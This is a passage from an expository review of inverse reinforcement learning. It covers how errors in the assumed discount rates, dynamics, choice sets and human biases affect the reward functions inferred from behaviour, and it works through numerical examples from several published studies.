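| 0 | −0.97 | 3 | 1.7 | 1.73 |
| −100 | −89.97 | 103 | 1.7 | 2.73 |
| 100 | 88.03 | −97 | 1.7 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 889.03 | −997 | 1.7 | −8.27 |

All four reward functions reproduce her 67 per cent exactly at the assumed rate. At her real rate, the last two rank the film above revising. Skalse and Abate use an example with the same structure, in which an agent can go straight to a final state or stop at another state on the way.

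An observer who kept using the rate of 0.89 for this decision would still predict her behaviour perfectly. The mistake would appear only if someone used the reward function with her real rate, for instance to plan on her behalf. An error of 0.01 in the rate also becomes a serious mistake only when the rewards are enormous and almost cancel. The rewards that fit with the smallest sum of squares are about 0.95 for revising and 0.84 for the exam. They make revising worth 1.71 at her real rate, which is almost exactly right, although they imply that she enjoys revising.

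Limiting the size of the rewards would therefore help with this student. If the exam reward had to be between -10 and 10, an error of 0.01 in the rate would change the value of revising by at most 0.1, too little to reverse a preference of 0.7. But it could reverse a preference of 0.05, so the limit does not restore the general guarantee. Skalse and Abate suggest that narrowing the set of possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, but the observer would have to be sure that the set included the true reward function.

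Errors in the discount rate are hard to avoid. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely. In their longer paper, they add that reinforcement learning researchers often choose the rate fairly arbitrarily, and that it can be hard to work out afterwards which rate produced a given policy. Many psychologists also think people do not discount at a constant rate. Whether a similar theorem holds for other patterns of discounting is an open question.

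### Wrong dynamics and small changes in behaviour

The observer also has to assume what each action leads to, or what the person believes it leads to. Skalse and Abate proved the same result for this assumption: if it is wrong at all, no guarantee below 0.5 is possible.

Suppose an action has two possible outcomes, and the observer assumes the person gives the first a probability of 80 per cent. Rewards of 100 for the first outcome and −400 for the second would average zero, so the observer could add this pair to any reward function without changing how well it fits the person's choices. If the person actually gives the first outcome a probability of 81 per cent, the pair averages +5 and makes the action look more attractive. Scaling up both rewards would increase the effect.

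With bigger errors, the rewards need not be so extreme. Skalse and Abate describe an agent on a grid where a step to the right may go straight or slip diagonally up or down, each with a probability of one third. One reward function could give 1 for each of the three movements, and another could give −1 for going straight and 2 for either slip. Both average 1, so an agent on the slippery grid would step to the right equally often under either. On a grid without slipping, the first rewards the agent for stepping to the right and the second penalises it.

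Skalse and Abate also considered wrong models that always predict nearly the right policy. They proved that a model is robust to small changes in the policy exactly when reward functions that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. No continuous model, such as the Boltzmann model, meets this condition if reward functions count as far apart at any distance below 1, the maximum. A model is continuous if a slight change in the rewards changes the policy only slightly.

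The proof uses agents who are nearly indifferent between their options. A student with a beta of 1 who values revising 0.002 more than the film will revise on 50.05 per cent of evenings. If she values it 0.002 less, she will revise on 49.95 per cent. A change of a tenth of a percentage point in how often she revises is therefore enough to reverse the ranking inferred from her choices, and an observer would need about four million evenings to distinguish either rate from 50 per cent. The theorem applies to finite data as well as to wrong models, because a policy estimated from a sample is also slightly wrong.

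To solve the problem, the observer would have to limit the size of the part of the reward function that affects the ranking. Requiring every reward function to have the same overall size is not enough, because a reward function can combine a large potential, which has no effect on the ranking, with a tiny remainder that points in either direction. If the size of the remainder always lay between some minimum and some maximum, then under the Boltzmann model a small enough change in the policy would cause only a small error. This assumes that the agent is never close to indifferent overall and never so reliable that the observer can't tell from its choices how strong its preferences are. Many people satisfy this assumption in ordinary decisions, so I don't read the theorem as evidence that small errors usually ruin an inference.

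A wrong beta is harmless by this measure because it only rescales the inferred rewards. This holds only if the real beta is the same for every choice, so it does not apply to the customers who chose lunch carefully but skimmed the insurance page.

### The case for optimism

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. Their observer knows the reward function except for a list of parameters θ, and estimates these by maximum likelihood. They measure the error in the reward function by the squared straight-line distance between the estimated and true parameters, and the error in the behavioural model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. To calculate the divergence, they divide the probability of each choice under the person's real policy by its probability under the assumed model, and average the logarithm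 of this ratio over the choices the person makes. If a student revises on 67 per cent of evenings and the model predicts 60 per cent, the divergence is about 0.01.

Their first theorem shows that, for any record of choices from a continuous range of actions, it is possible to construct a person whose policy is as close as we like to the assumed model but whose real parameters are far from the estimate. The squared error is more than half the largest possible one.

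In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. The reward is highest for high numbers if θ is close to 1, and for low numbers if θ is close to 0. An observer sees a single choice close to 1 and concludes that θ is close to 1. But θ is really close to 0, and the person has a bias that makes them a billion times more likely to choose from a tiny interval around that number than they would otherwise be. The interval is so narrow that the policy as a whole barely changes.

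Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, with good reason. To keep the divergence below 0.01, the interval has to be so narrow that the person picks a number inside it only about once in 2,000 choices. The bias must also fall exactly at the recorded choice, and a person with a different θ would not have it.

Their main theorem excludes such people. It assumes that both the real policy and the assumed model are strongly log-concave, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of θ, curves downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least some positive number c. It follows that

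average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The average divergence covers only the states the person visits and only their real reward function. As the model improves, the limit on the error shrinks in proportion.

A larger c gives a tighter limit. Suppose the only unknown is the gap between the student's values for revising and the film, which the observer knows to be between −3 and 3. With a beta of 1, c is about 0.045, so a divergence of 0.01 limits the typical error to about 0.7. With a beta of 0.1, c is about 0.0024 and the same divergence gives a limit of about 2.9, which is little help given that range. The curvature equals the Fisher information in a single choice, so the guarantee weakens as choices become more random.

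Hong and colleagues argue that log-concavity is natural because someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding. But they also give a simple exception, a small grid where going up from the central square is the best move if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. Seeing someone go up is then evidence for both the low and the high range, and a small error in the model could move the estimate from one to the other.

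They also derived limits for particular biases. If the person's discount rate is γ* and the observer assumes γ, the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ − γ*| / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ*)]

A similar limit holds for wrong beliefs about the dynamics. Both limits are very loose. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and rates of 0.98 and 0.97, the formula allows a divergence as high as 500, although a difference of 0.01 is already noticeable. The formula does show that the divergence falls to zero as the two rates approach each other, if the rewards are bounded.

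### Gridworlds and a lunar lander

Hong and colleagues then tested whether the error stays small under more natural biases. In three gridworlds, a simulated person could risk falling into lava to reach a distant goal worth 3, or stop at a nearer square worth 1. Each move had a 30 per cent chance of going in the wrong direction. The observer knew everything except the goal's value and assumed the person was noisily optimal.

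Some of the simulated people underestimated the chance of a wrong move, so they went for the goal too readily. Others discounted the future too heavily and tended to stop at the nearer square. In both cases, the error in the estimated value of the goal grew less than proportionally with the divergence between the real and assumed policies. The size of a person's mistake about the dynamics predicted the estimation error less well, because the same mistake changed behaviour more in one grid than in another.

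The second set of experiments used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position from how the player flew. Simulated players who misjudged the engines' power, or who had not finished learning the game, produced the same pattern as in the grids.

Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the game and trained a single policy to imitate them all. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers treated the imitation policy as the real person and gave the observer a series of models that mixed it with a near-optimal player in different proportions. The more of the imitation policy a model contained, the more accurate the inferred position of the pad was. The researchers found no case where a small error in the model led to a large error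 in the estimate.

This is good evidence that the adversarial construction is not typical, but the test was easy. Each improved model was a blend that already contained the right answer, whereas a researcher who adds a known bias to a model may correct one mistake and leave others that had offset it. The observer also had to infer only one number in each experiment. According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues used many models from behavioural psychology and also found that wrong models can cause large errors and that reducing the misspecification reduces those errors.

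### Why the two groups disagree

The number of unknowns explains much of the disagreement. Suppose the observer who assumes a rate of 0.89 already knows that revising has a reward of −1 for the student, and only has to infer the reward for the exam. The equation is then −1 + 0.89 × exam = 1.7, which gives about 3.03 instead of 3, so a small error in the rate causes a small error in the reward. When the reward for revising was also unknown, the observer could conclude from the same error in the rate that the student would rather watch the film.

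With two unknowns, the observer can raise one reward and lower the other without changing the fit. The log-likelihood is flat in that direction, so it lacks the curvature that Hong and colleagues require. They assume that a single set of parameters fits best, and regard the lack of a unique answer as a separate problem from a wrong model. Skalse and Abate reply that this assumption fails in most real cases. I think they are right that the two problems cannot be separated, because their discount-rate theorem depends on the flat directions, which are harmless only at the right rate.

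The groups also ask for different kinds of guarantee. Skalse and Abate count a model as failing if there is one bad pair of reward functions, even if the model would work for nearly every person an observer is likely to meet. They acknowledge this and suggest that future work could examine whether the error is small with high probability. Hong and colleagues' main theorem is about the average over possible records from one person, which is closer to what an engineer needs, but it does not cover people who violate its assumptions.

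The two measures of distance can also conflict. If the student's preference for revising is 0.002 and the observer infers −0.002, Hong and colleagues would record a tiny error, while Skalse and Abate would record the largest possible one. The tiny error is the better description if the observer only wants to know how much she would lose tonight, but a machine that maximised the inferred reward function would choose the wrong option every time. Hong and colleagues compare parameters because they want to cover new environments, and they accept that some environments would amplify even a small difference between the inferred and true rewards.

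A practitioner can check only some of these assumptions. They cannot check whether the real policy is strongly log-concave, because that depends on what a person would do if they had reward functions that they do not have. But they know the assumed model, so they can calculate whether several reward functions fit equally well under it. Running the fit from different starting points is a crude test, and measuring the curvature at the best fit is a better one. If there are flat directions, the practitioner should refit with slightly different discount rates and dynamics and check whether the important conclusions still hold. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on their limit when its conditions do not hold could make a catastrophic error without noticing.

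This check is most likely to succeed on narrow tasks. The position of a landing pad is one number, and a designer can write down everything else about the game. A machine that tried to learn everything a person cares about would have far more unknowns, and Skalse and Abate's pessimism seems to me more justified there.

### Options the person never considered

An observer can also be wrong about what a person was choosing between. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging. A cheaper, larger packet is on the shelf, but the shopper does not notice it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

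If the shopper noticed only one packet, they would buy it with probability 1 under every reward function, so the purchase is no evidence about what they like. The robot counts the purchase as evidence only because it included an option the shopper didn't notice in the sum in the Boltzmann formula.

Freedman and colleagues simulated people showing a robot a route across a grid that contained lava. They varied which routes the person considered and which the robot assumed the person had considered, testing 24 cases of each kind of mistake. They measured regret, the reward the robot lost by not knowing the person's real options. Median regret was zero for every kind of mistake, because the mistake usually did not change the robot's final route.

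The mistake sometimes helped. When the best route was on both lists, the average regret was 0.04 if the robot's list was too short and −0.04 if it was too long, so a list that was too long made the robot do slightly better on average than the right list. This symmetry follows from a theorem. If the person would choose the same route from either list, and swapping the person's list with the robot's gives an equally likely case, then every harmful case has a helpful counterpart and the expected regret is zero.

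The worst results came when the person had overlooked the best route and the robot had also left out some routes that the person did consider. Regret averaged 2.06 in these cases and was 24.7 in one of them. For example, a person might consider only two long routes through lava and pick the one with slightly less of it. The robot leaves out the other route and assumes that the person turned down several shorter, safer ones. It concludes that the person likes long walks and lava, when in fact the person dislikes both.

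Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err on the side of assuming a long list of options. If the list includes everything the person considered, the route they chose is less likely to be the worst on it, so a complete reversal is less likely. Smaller errors can still occur. The average regret was still 0.23 when the robot's list included all the person's options and a better route they had overlooked. The peanut shopper is an example of this.

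Freedman and colleagues drew most of the lists at random, which they admit is unrealistic. In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people might if they took "goal" to mean the end of the journey. The robot also considered a route that avoided the lava by never reaching the goal, and its regret was 0.67. An engineer could easily make that mistake, and asking the person which routes they considered would probably reveal it.

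### People who nearly fit the model

Some wrong models still allow a good inference. Skalse and Abate proved that the Boltzmann model tolerates a misspecification, within a margin ε, exactly when each person behaves like a Boltzmann-rational agent whose reward function is within ε of that person's. Someone slightly mistaken about the purpose of a task could behave this way.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculated what an observer can learn from a limited number of demonstrations by someone like this. They measure how much value a machine would lose, by the person's true reward function, if it acted on the inferred one. Leaving out constants, their limit is

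machine's loss ≤ estimation error + person's own loss

The estimation error shrinks as the observer collects more demonstrations. The person's own loss, which is what they give up by not behaving as the model assumes they would with their true reward function, does not change with the number of demonstrations.

They apply the result to an observer who assumes the wrong beta. The person's own loss then grows at most with the square of the relative error in beta, so halving the error cuts the maximum loss to a quarter. Skalse and Abate found that a wrong beta does no harm, but they compared only how reward functions rank policies. Villin and colleagues assume that the agent also values some randomness in its actions, so doubling every reward changes how random its best policy is.

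This guarantee is more precise than the earlier ones, but it requires the person to be very close to the model. With a beta of 1, a task of 20 steps and features of standard size, the parameters that explain the person's behaviour must be within about 0.002 of the true ones, at least in the directions that demonstrations can reveal. The allowed difference shrinks roughly with the square of the number of steps. Even when the condition holds, the observer can only expect the machine to do about as well as the person. If someone makes the same small mistake in every demonstration, a machine that learns from them may keep making it.

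## Inferring goals from systematically biased behaviour

A machine can avoid copying someone's mistakes if it knows what kind of mistakes they make. If a man always underestimates how long a journey will take, his late arrivals are poor evidence that he likes being late. Some biases are regular enough to write as equations. The machine can then infer the goal using such an equation as its behavioural model, instead of assuming exact or Boltzmann rationality.

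### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, inferred preferences from choices distorted by false beliefs or hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter multiplies the value of an outcome d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how impatient they are. With k at 1 and delays in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so the person takes $100 today. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the first is worth $3.44 now and the second $3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

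In the main example, Alice sets off towards a vegetarian café but eats at a donut shop on the way instead. Another branch of the same shop was slightly closer to where she started, so her route was inefficient whichever lunch she prefers.

Suppose k is 1, a donut is worth 6 to her and lunch at the café is worth 12. When she sets off, the nearer branch is 4 steps away, the branch on her route is 5 and the café is 8. Their discounted values are 6/5 = 1.2, 6/6 = 1 and 12/9 = 1.33, so she heads for the café. One step from the branch on her route, a donut is worth 6/2 = 3, while the café, still 4 steps away, is worth 12/5 = 2.4, so she goes in for a donut. If she discounted at a constant rate, the ratio between these two values would stay the same as she walked, because the café is always three steps farther than the branch, and she would not have changed her mind.

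An observer who knows k and the value of a donut can infer that the café is worth between 10.8 and 15 to Alice. If it were worth less, she would have gone straight to the nearer branch, and if it were worth more, she would have walked past the second one.

Alice is naive, meaning she does not foresee that she will change her mind. Beth, who has similar tastes, is sophisticated. She predicts that she would give in at the donut shop, so she avoids it by taking a longer route to the café.

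Evans and colleagues wrote a program that compares many possible agents. The agents differ in their utilities, their beliefs about which places are open, how impatient they are and how noisy their choices are. Some are naive, some are sophisticated, and some don't discount at all. The program calculates how likely each agent would be to take the observed route, then uses this to update the probability it initially gave that agent. From Alice's route, it infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive and likes the café somewhat more than the donut shop. If a noodle shop along Beth's route is closed, another possible explanation is that she was heading there without knowing it was closed.

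In a third example, someone eats at the donut shop twice and at the café once. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that they prefer donuts and treats the café visit as noise. But on that visit they took the long way round, as Beth did. The program therefore gives a 59 per cent probability that they prefer the café, and a higher probability if its prior makes very noisy agents less likely.

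The researchers compared these inferences with people's judgements. They showed the routes to 120 people, along with earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, and explanations about temptation received the highest ratings. In a second experiment, 71 people saw one of the routes without this background and wrote their own explanations. They gave false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the program also ranked these explanations higher. In the third example, 54 per cent of 50 people thought the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, which is consistent with an even split.

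This is reasonable evidence that people allow for temptation and ignorance when they interpret each other. It is weaker evidence that their inferences are correct, because the walkers were fictional and had no real preferences to check the inferences against. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement. The program could also detect only the biases that the researchers had listed in advance.

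### Biases as changes to one equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, covered more biases by writing each one as a change to the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

V(s) is the value of state s. For each action, the agent adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state, averaging over the states the action might lead to. The value of the state is the total for the best action. For the student with an exam tomorrow, that is the 1.7 she expects from revising. A computer can solve the equation by starting with rough values and applying the equation repeatedly until the values settle.

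| Bias | Change to the equation |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | Replace the maximum with an average that favours better actions |
| Illusion of control | Raise the probabilities to a power n and rescale them, so that likely outcomes seem more certain |
| Optimism or pessimism | Shift probability towards good outcomes or bad ones |
| Loss aversion | Compress large rewards and change the weight on losses |
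| Focus on the peak | Count the largest reward along the way instead of the sum |
| Impatience | Lower γ |
| Short horizon | Apply the equation only h times, which ignores everything later |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Discount the near future more steeply than the distant future |

For example, a student with a horizon of one step compares only the immediate rewards, −1 for revising and 1 for the film, so she watches the film no matter how much she cares about the exam.

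Chan and colleagues simulated agents with these biases because they could not choose a real person's bias or check what a real person wanted. They generated 20 random problems, each with ten states and two actions. Three states carried rewards, each with four possible values, which gave 64 candidate reward functions. The observer knew the agent's exact bias and updated its probabilities after watching up to 30 steps. Its log loss was minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower is better. An observer that gave all 64 candidates equal probability would score 4.16.

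For seven of the eight biases, all but loss aversion, the observer learned more from the biased agent than from a perfectly rational one at one or more strengths of the bias. It learned most from optimism, followed by the illusion of control with n at 0.1 and Boltzmann noise with a beta of 10. (An n of 0.1 is the reverse of an illusion of control, since it makes all the possible outcomes seem almost equally likely.) The comparison used the best strength of each bias, and many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference harder. The results are therefore good evidence that a bias can help an observer, but they do not show how often real biases do.

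### Why a biased agent can reveal more

In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, an agent on a small grid can take a detour round a hole to a reward of 4, or go to a nearer square that is worth either 1 or nothing. A rational agent takes the detour either way, so its behaviour does not reveal what the nearer square is worth. A short-sighted agent goes to the nearer square if it is worth 1 and takes the detour if it is worth nothing. An observer who knows that the agent is short-sighted can therefore infer the square's value from the agent's choice.

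Mutual information measures this difference:

I(reward; policy) = H(reward) − H(reward | policy)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the observer's uncertainty about the reward function before seeing any behaviour, and the second is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing the agent's whole policy. With 64 equally likely reward functions, the first term is log 64, or 4.16. The mutual information is zero if every reward function leads to the same policy, and 4.16 if each leads to a different policy, because the observer can then identify the reward function exactly.

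Optimal agents can be uninformative because one action may be best under many reward functions. Suppose an exam may be worth 3, 4 or 5 to a student. An optimal student revises every evening in each case. A Boltzmann-rational student with a beta of 1 revises on 67, 83 or 92 per cent of evenings respectively, so an observer who knows her beta and the other rewards can work out the exam's value by watching enough evenings. Chan and colleagues proved that there are problems with arbitrarily many candidate reward functions in which an observer can identify the true one from Boltzmann-rational behaviour but learns nothing about it from optimal behaviour.

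They found the same effect in a driving simulator, where a driver had to merge into a lane between other cars. The driver had one of four reward functions and planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead.

| Planning horizon | Log loss | Information gained |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.562 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.004 |

The observer learned almost nothing from the driver with the longest horizon, because that driver merged between the same two cars under every reward function. The observer's log loss was close to 1.386, the result of guessing among four equally likely reward functions. With a horizon of 3 or 5, a driver who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake, but this behaviour was still not enough to identify the exact reward function. Sorting the four reward functions into two pairs would give an information gain of 0.69, and separating one from the other three would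 give 0.56. Both values are close to the observed figures.

Another inference method gave a reward function that pointed in nearly the same direction as the true one when the horizon was 3, with a cosine similarity of 0.999, but the similarity was only 0.35 when the horizon was 7. A car that maximised the horizon-7 reward function still earned a normalised return of 0.86, compared with 0.94 for the horizon-3 function, so the missing information made little difference in this task. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. For driving, this training would require a simulator.

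### Mistaking a bias for noise

All these gains depend on the observer knowing about the bias. When Chan and colleagues' observer instead assumed that every agent was Boltzmann-rational with a beta of 10, its inferences were much worse, in some cases worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior.

Suppose a short-sighted agent walks to a small reward at the bottom of a grid because it cannot see a large one at the top. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality reasons that the agent would probably have gone to the top if the reward there were much larger, and so concludes that the top reward is not much larger. Further behaviour of the same kind makes the observer more confident in this wrong conclusion. With two equally likely reward functions, an observer who keeps the prior has a log loss of 0.69, while one who becomes 99 per cent sure of the wrong function has a log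 loss of 4.6.

The observer did not need an exact model of the bias. It often did much better than with the Boltzmann model even when it assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength. It also did better than with that model when it confused two forms of short-sightedness, such as a low γ and a short horizon.

This result is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's theorem about wrong discount rates, because Chan and colleagues' observer had only a short list of candidates with moderate rewards. An engineer who can write such a list has good reason to model a known bias, even if only roughly.

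### Learning the bias along with the goal

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, and assuming the wrong one can be harmful. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. People often underestimate how long a task will take, but an observer who instead attributes the missed deadline to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night. An assistant that believed this might delete the paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

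Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias from data. They represented the demonstrator's planning with a neural network that takes an environment and a reward function and returns a policy. An unrestricted network could fit any behaviour with any reward function, so they needed further assumptions.

They first assumed that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. Shah told the researcher Daniel Filan in an interview that this was hard to define formally. In the code, they used a single network for all the environments and relied on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions. This rules out explaining the behaviour in each environment by a different way of planning, but it still allows an agent that always minimises the reverse of the true reward function.

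To exclude that agent, one version of the method assumed that the researchers already knew the demonstrator's reward function in some tasks. They trained the network on those tasks to learn how the demonstrator plans, then froze the network and searched for the reward functions that would make it reproduce the behaviour in the remaining tasks.

The other version assumed the demonstrator was close to optimal. The researchers first trained the network to imitate optimal plans, then adjusted it and the reward functions together to fit the demonstrator. Because the network started near optimal planning, it was unlikely to end up at the opposite extreme.

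Shah and colleagues tested both versions on simulated agents in grids, including naive and sophisticated discounters and agents that were overconfident, underconfident or short-sighted. Shah told Filan that when they fitted the network and rewards together without the extra assumptions, maximising the inferred reward functions earned about zero on average, the same as maximising random ones would have. With the assumptions, learning the bias could give better results than assuming the wrong one. But replacing exact planning with a neural network reduced performance more than learning the bias improved it, even when some reward functions were known. They conclude that a practical system needs to combine learning from data with what psychologists already know about biases.

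Part of the loss may have come from the networks available in 2019. Shah worked out the weights by hand and found that an early version of the network could not represent optimal planning. Adding a layer made the learned version work much better. A more accurate network could reduce this loss but would still need the assumptions.

Those assumptions would not work for everyone. An observer who assumes that the woman who smokes but says she wants to stop is close to optimal would naturally conclude that she wants to smoke. Learning how she plans from tasks with known goals might not help either. An observer who saw her take an umbrella whenever it rained would learn that she generally does what she wants, and would again conclude that she wants to smoke. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

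It is also hard to find tasks in which a person's reward function is known. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, because two tickets double the chance of winning and so are worth exactly twice as much as one. This avoids the problem that a second $100 may be worth less to someone than the first. But the method assumes that people weigh probabilities correctly, which an observer may need to test.

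### Attention

In some activities the goal is fairly clear. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With the goal fixed and some restrictions on the players' possible beliefs, the researchers could infer how each player thought the direction of a serve affected the chance of winning.

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, used the same strategy to study attention. They assume that a driver makes a plan using only some of the objects in view. Good plans make a set of objects worth attending to, but each additional object costs effort. Drivers also have habits. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may look out for ice, while someone from southern California may overlook it. The probability that a driver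 attends to a set C is

P(C) ∝ exp( value of the resulting plan − number of objects in C + Σ λᵢ × number of objects of type i in C )

A positive λ means the driver tends to notice that type of object, and a negative λ means the driver tends to ignore it.

In a simple driving game, reaching the goal earned a reward of 100, while hitting a traffic cone carried a penalty of 10 and hitting a parked car a penalty of 100. Ice carried no penalty itself, but the car slipped sideways on it 40 per cent of the time. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers and estimated each driver's three λ's from 125 trips. The estimates were accurate for ice and cones but less accurate for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that nearly every driver attends to parked cars, whatever their habits, so their behaviour gives little evidence of those habits.

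Ordinary IRL, when fitted to a driver who overlooked ice, had to attribute the behaviour to an extra reward for driving on ice. No combination of extra reward, noise and discount rate reproduced the behaviour well. The fitted driver was more erratic, sometimes failed to reach the goal, and mostly used one patch of ice, while the original used two about equally. An unrestricted reward function could have fitted the behaviour, but if the reward function is restricted in simple, sensible ways, a bias may leave a pattern that preferences cannot explain.

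The method also worked in ten more realistic scenes based on recordings of real traffic, where 12 minutes of simulated driving was enough to estimate a driver's habits. In every test, however, the driver being studied was a computer program. The researchers also knew the driver's goals, listed the possible habits in advance, and assumed that the driver's attention stayed fixed for the whole trip, although a real driver who overlooks a patch of ice may well notice it after starting to slide.

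### Foresight

If people want the same things but plan different distances ahead, an observer can sometimes infer both what they want and how far ahead each of them plans. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result by Yao and co-authors that observing experts with different planning horizons can identify both their rewards and their discount rates.

The student's exam shows why this helps. Suppose a classmate has the same rewards and the same beta of 1, but never looks beyond this evening. The classmate revises on 12 per cent of evenings, which implies that revising is worth 2 less than the film without the exam. The student revises on 67 per cent of evenings, so to her revising is worth 0.7 more than the film. The difference of 2.7 must come from the exam. The observer can now reject the reward function in which she simply enjoys revising, even though it fitted her behaviour perfectly. But this works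 only if the two have the same rewards. If the classmate is just as far-sighted but cares less about the exam, the inference is wrong.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) allows one person's foresight to change from moment to moment. Its method learns several policies that share a reward function but plan different numbers of steps ahead. It then learns how much weight to give each policy in each situation. The inference again depends on assuming a shared reward function, which forces the method to explain differences in behaviour by differences in foresight.

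The data came from real people playing two simulated games. In one, 52 people crossed a road on foot, and in the other, 47 people overtook cars on a highway. The table gives the share of moves in new episodes that each method predicted correctly.

| Method | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, no limit on foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth of foresight | 61.0% | 65.4% |
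| Foresight that varies by situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Varying the foresight clearly improved the predictions, though imitating people without inferring any goal predicted them better still. It is less clear whether the method also improved the inferred goals. Its reward functions correlated at about 0.75 and 0.86 with those from the standard method, not much lower than the correlations between repeated runs of the same method. The inferred goals therefore seem fairly similar, and most of the improvement seems to come from a better model of planning.

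The evidence that the method measures real foresight is also limited. In the overtaking game, the estimated change in foresight near other cars differed considerably between training runs. More impulsive people tended to look less far ahead near a car in the crossing game, though this correlation was not statistically significant, and further ahead in the overtaking game. Kim and colleagues note that in both games this was a larger version of the group's usual change. They propose a more direct test: putting people under time pressure to see whether their estimated foresight falls.

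### People who are still learning what they like

Someone with a new film subscription may try comedies, documentaries and horror before discovering that they like thrillers best. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from choices made during this process. The observer sees which films the viewer picks but not how much the viewer enjoys them.

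The first assumption is only that the viewer's average regret per evening, compared with always choosing the best type of film, shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do well by treating the viewer's latest choice as the best. If enjoyment is measured from 0 to 1, the observer's total loss from doing this is at most 1 more than the viewer's total regret.

An observer cannot always learn from someone's choices how much better the best option is than the others. A viewer who settles on thrillers may find comedies nearly as good or unbearable, and could make the same choices either way. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that for any method of estimating the rewards, there is a viewer for whom the total error grows in proportion to the number of choices.

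If the viewer instead becomes Boltzmann-rational, the observer can infer how close the two options are from how often the viewer still chooses a comedy, by finding the rewards that would produce those frequencies. Suppose thrillers are worth 1 more than comedies to a viewer with a beta of 1, who spends the first 100 evenings thinking the two are equally good. The observer's estimate of the gap will be around 0 after those 100 evenings, but about 0.89 after 1,000 evenings and 0.99 after 10,000, because the early choices make up a shrinking share of the total.

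This works only if the observer knows beta and the viewer's opinions approach the truth quickly enough for the early errors to become unimportant. Someone who gives up on horror after one bad film may never meet the second condition. The model also leaves out curiosity, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge. If the viewer picks a documentary just to find out what documentaries are like, the observer will take the choice as evidence that the viewer likes them.

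### When the observer is missing information

Some behaviour looks mistaken only because the observer knows less than the person choosing. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors choosing between two treatments. Treatment A is better for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B for the rest. The doctors measure blood pressure and always choose correctly, but the hospital's dataset leaves out those readings.

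An observer who uses the Boltzmann model with a beta of 1 will conclude that B is better by about 1.1 and doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time. A machine that maximised this reward function would give B to everyone, including the patients who need A. An observer who trusts the doctors would instead infer that something is missing from the data. Economists make a similar assumption when they attribute apparently random choices to tastes they cannot see.

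Benac and colleagues estimate how much information is missing from the record. They first fit an ordinary reward function to the recorded information. They then keep that function fixed and look for the smallest adjustment to each patient's rewards that would make the doctors' decisions appear nearly optimal.

They tested this in simulated navigation tasks where the agent knew which way to turn at a fork but the observer did not. The average adjustment was 1.2 when one hidden fact determined a single turn, 1.1 when one fact determined two turns, and 2.7 when two facts each determined a turn. The adjustment therefore depended on how much information was missing rather than on how many turns it affected.

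They also used real records of how intensive care staff treated low blood pressure. When the observer knew only the time, the average adjustment was 13.7. Adding measurements that were poor predictors of treatment barely changed it, but adding all the measurements reduced it to 5.6. Even with all the measurements included, the adjustments raised the share of decisions that the model matched from 63 to 89 per cent. That rise is less informative, because the method fits a separate adjustment to each patient's own record.

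The estimate assumes that the staff were nearly optimal. If some of them had made mistakes, the method would have attributed those to missing information too. In the example with two treatments, the hospital could check by recording blood pressure for some new patients. If the doctors choose A only when blood pressure is low, the apparent mistakes were good decisions. If they choose A equally often when it is high, blood pressure does not explain their choices, and they may be making mistakes.

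## What can be recovered in place of a utility function

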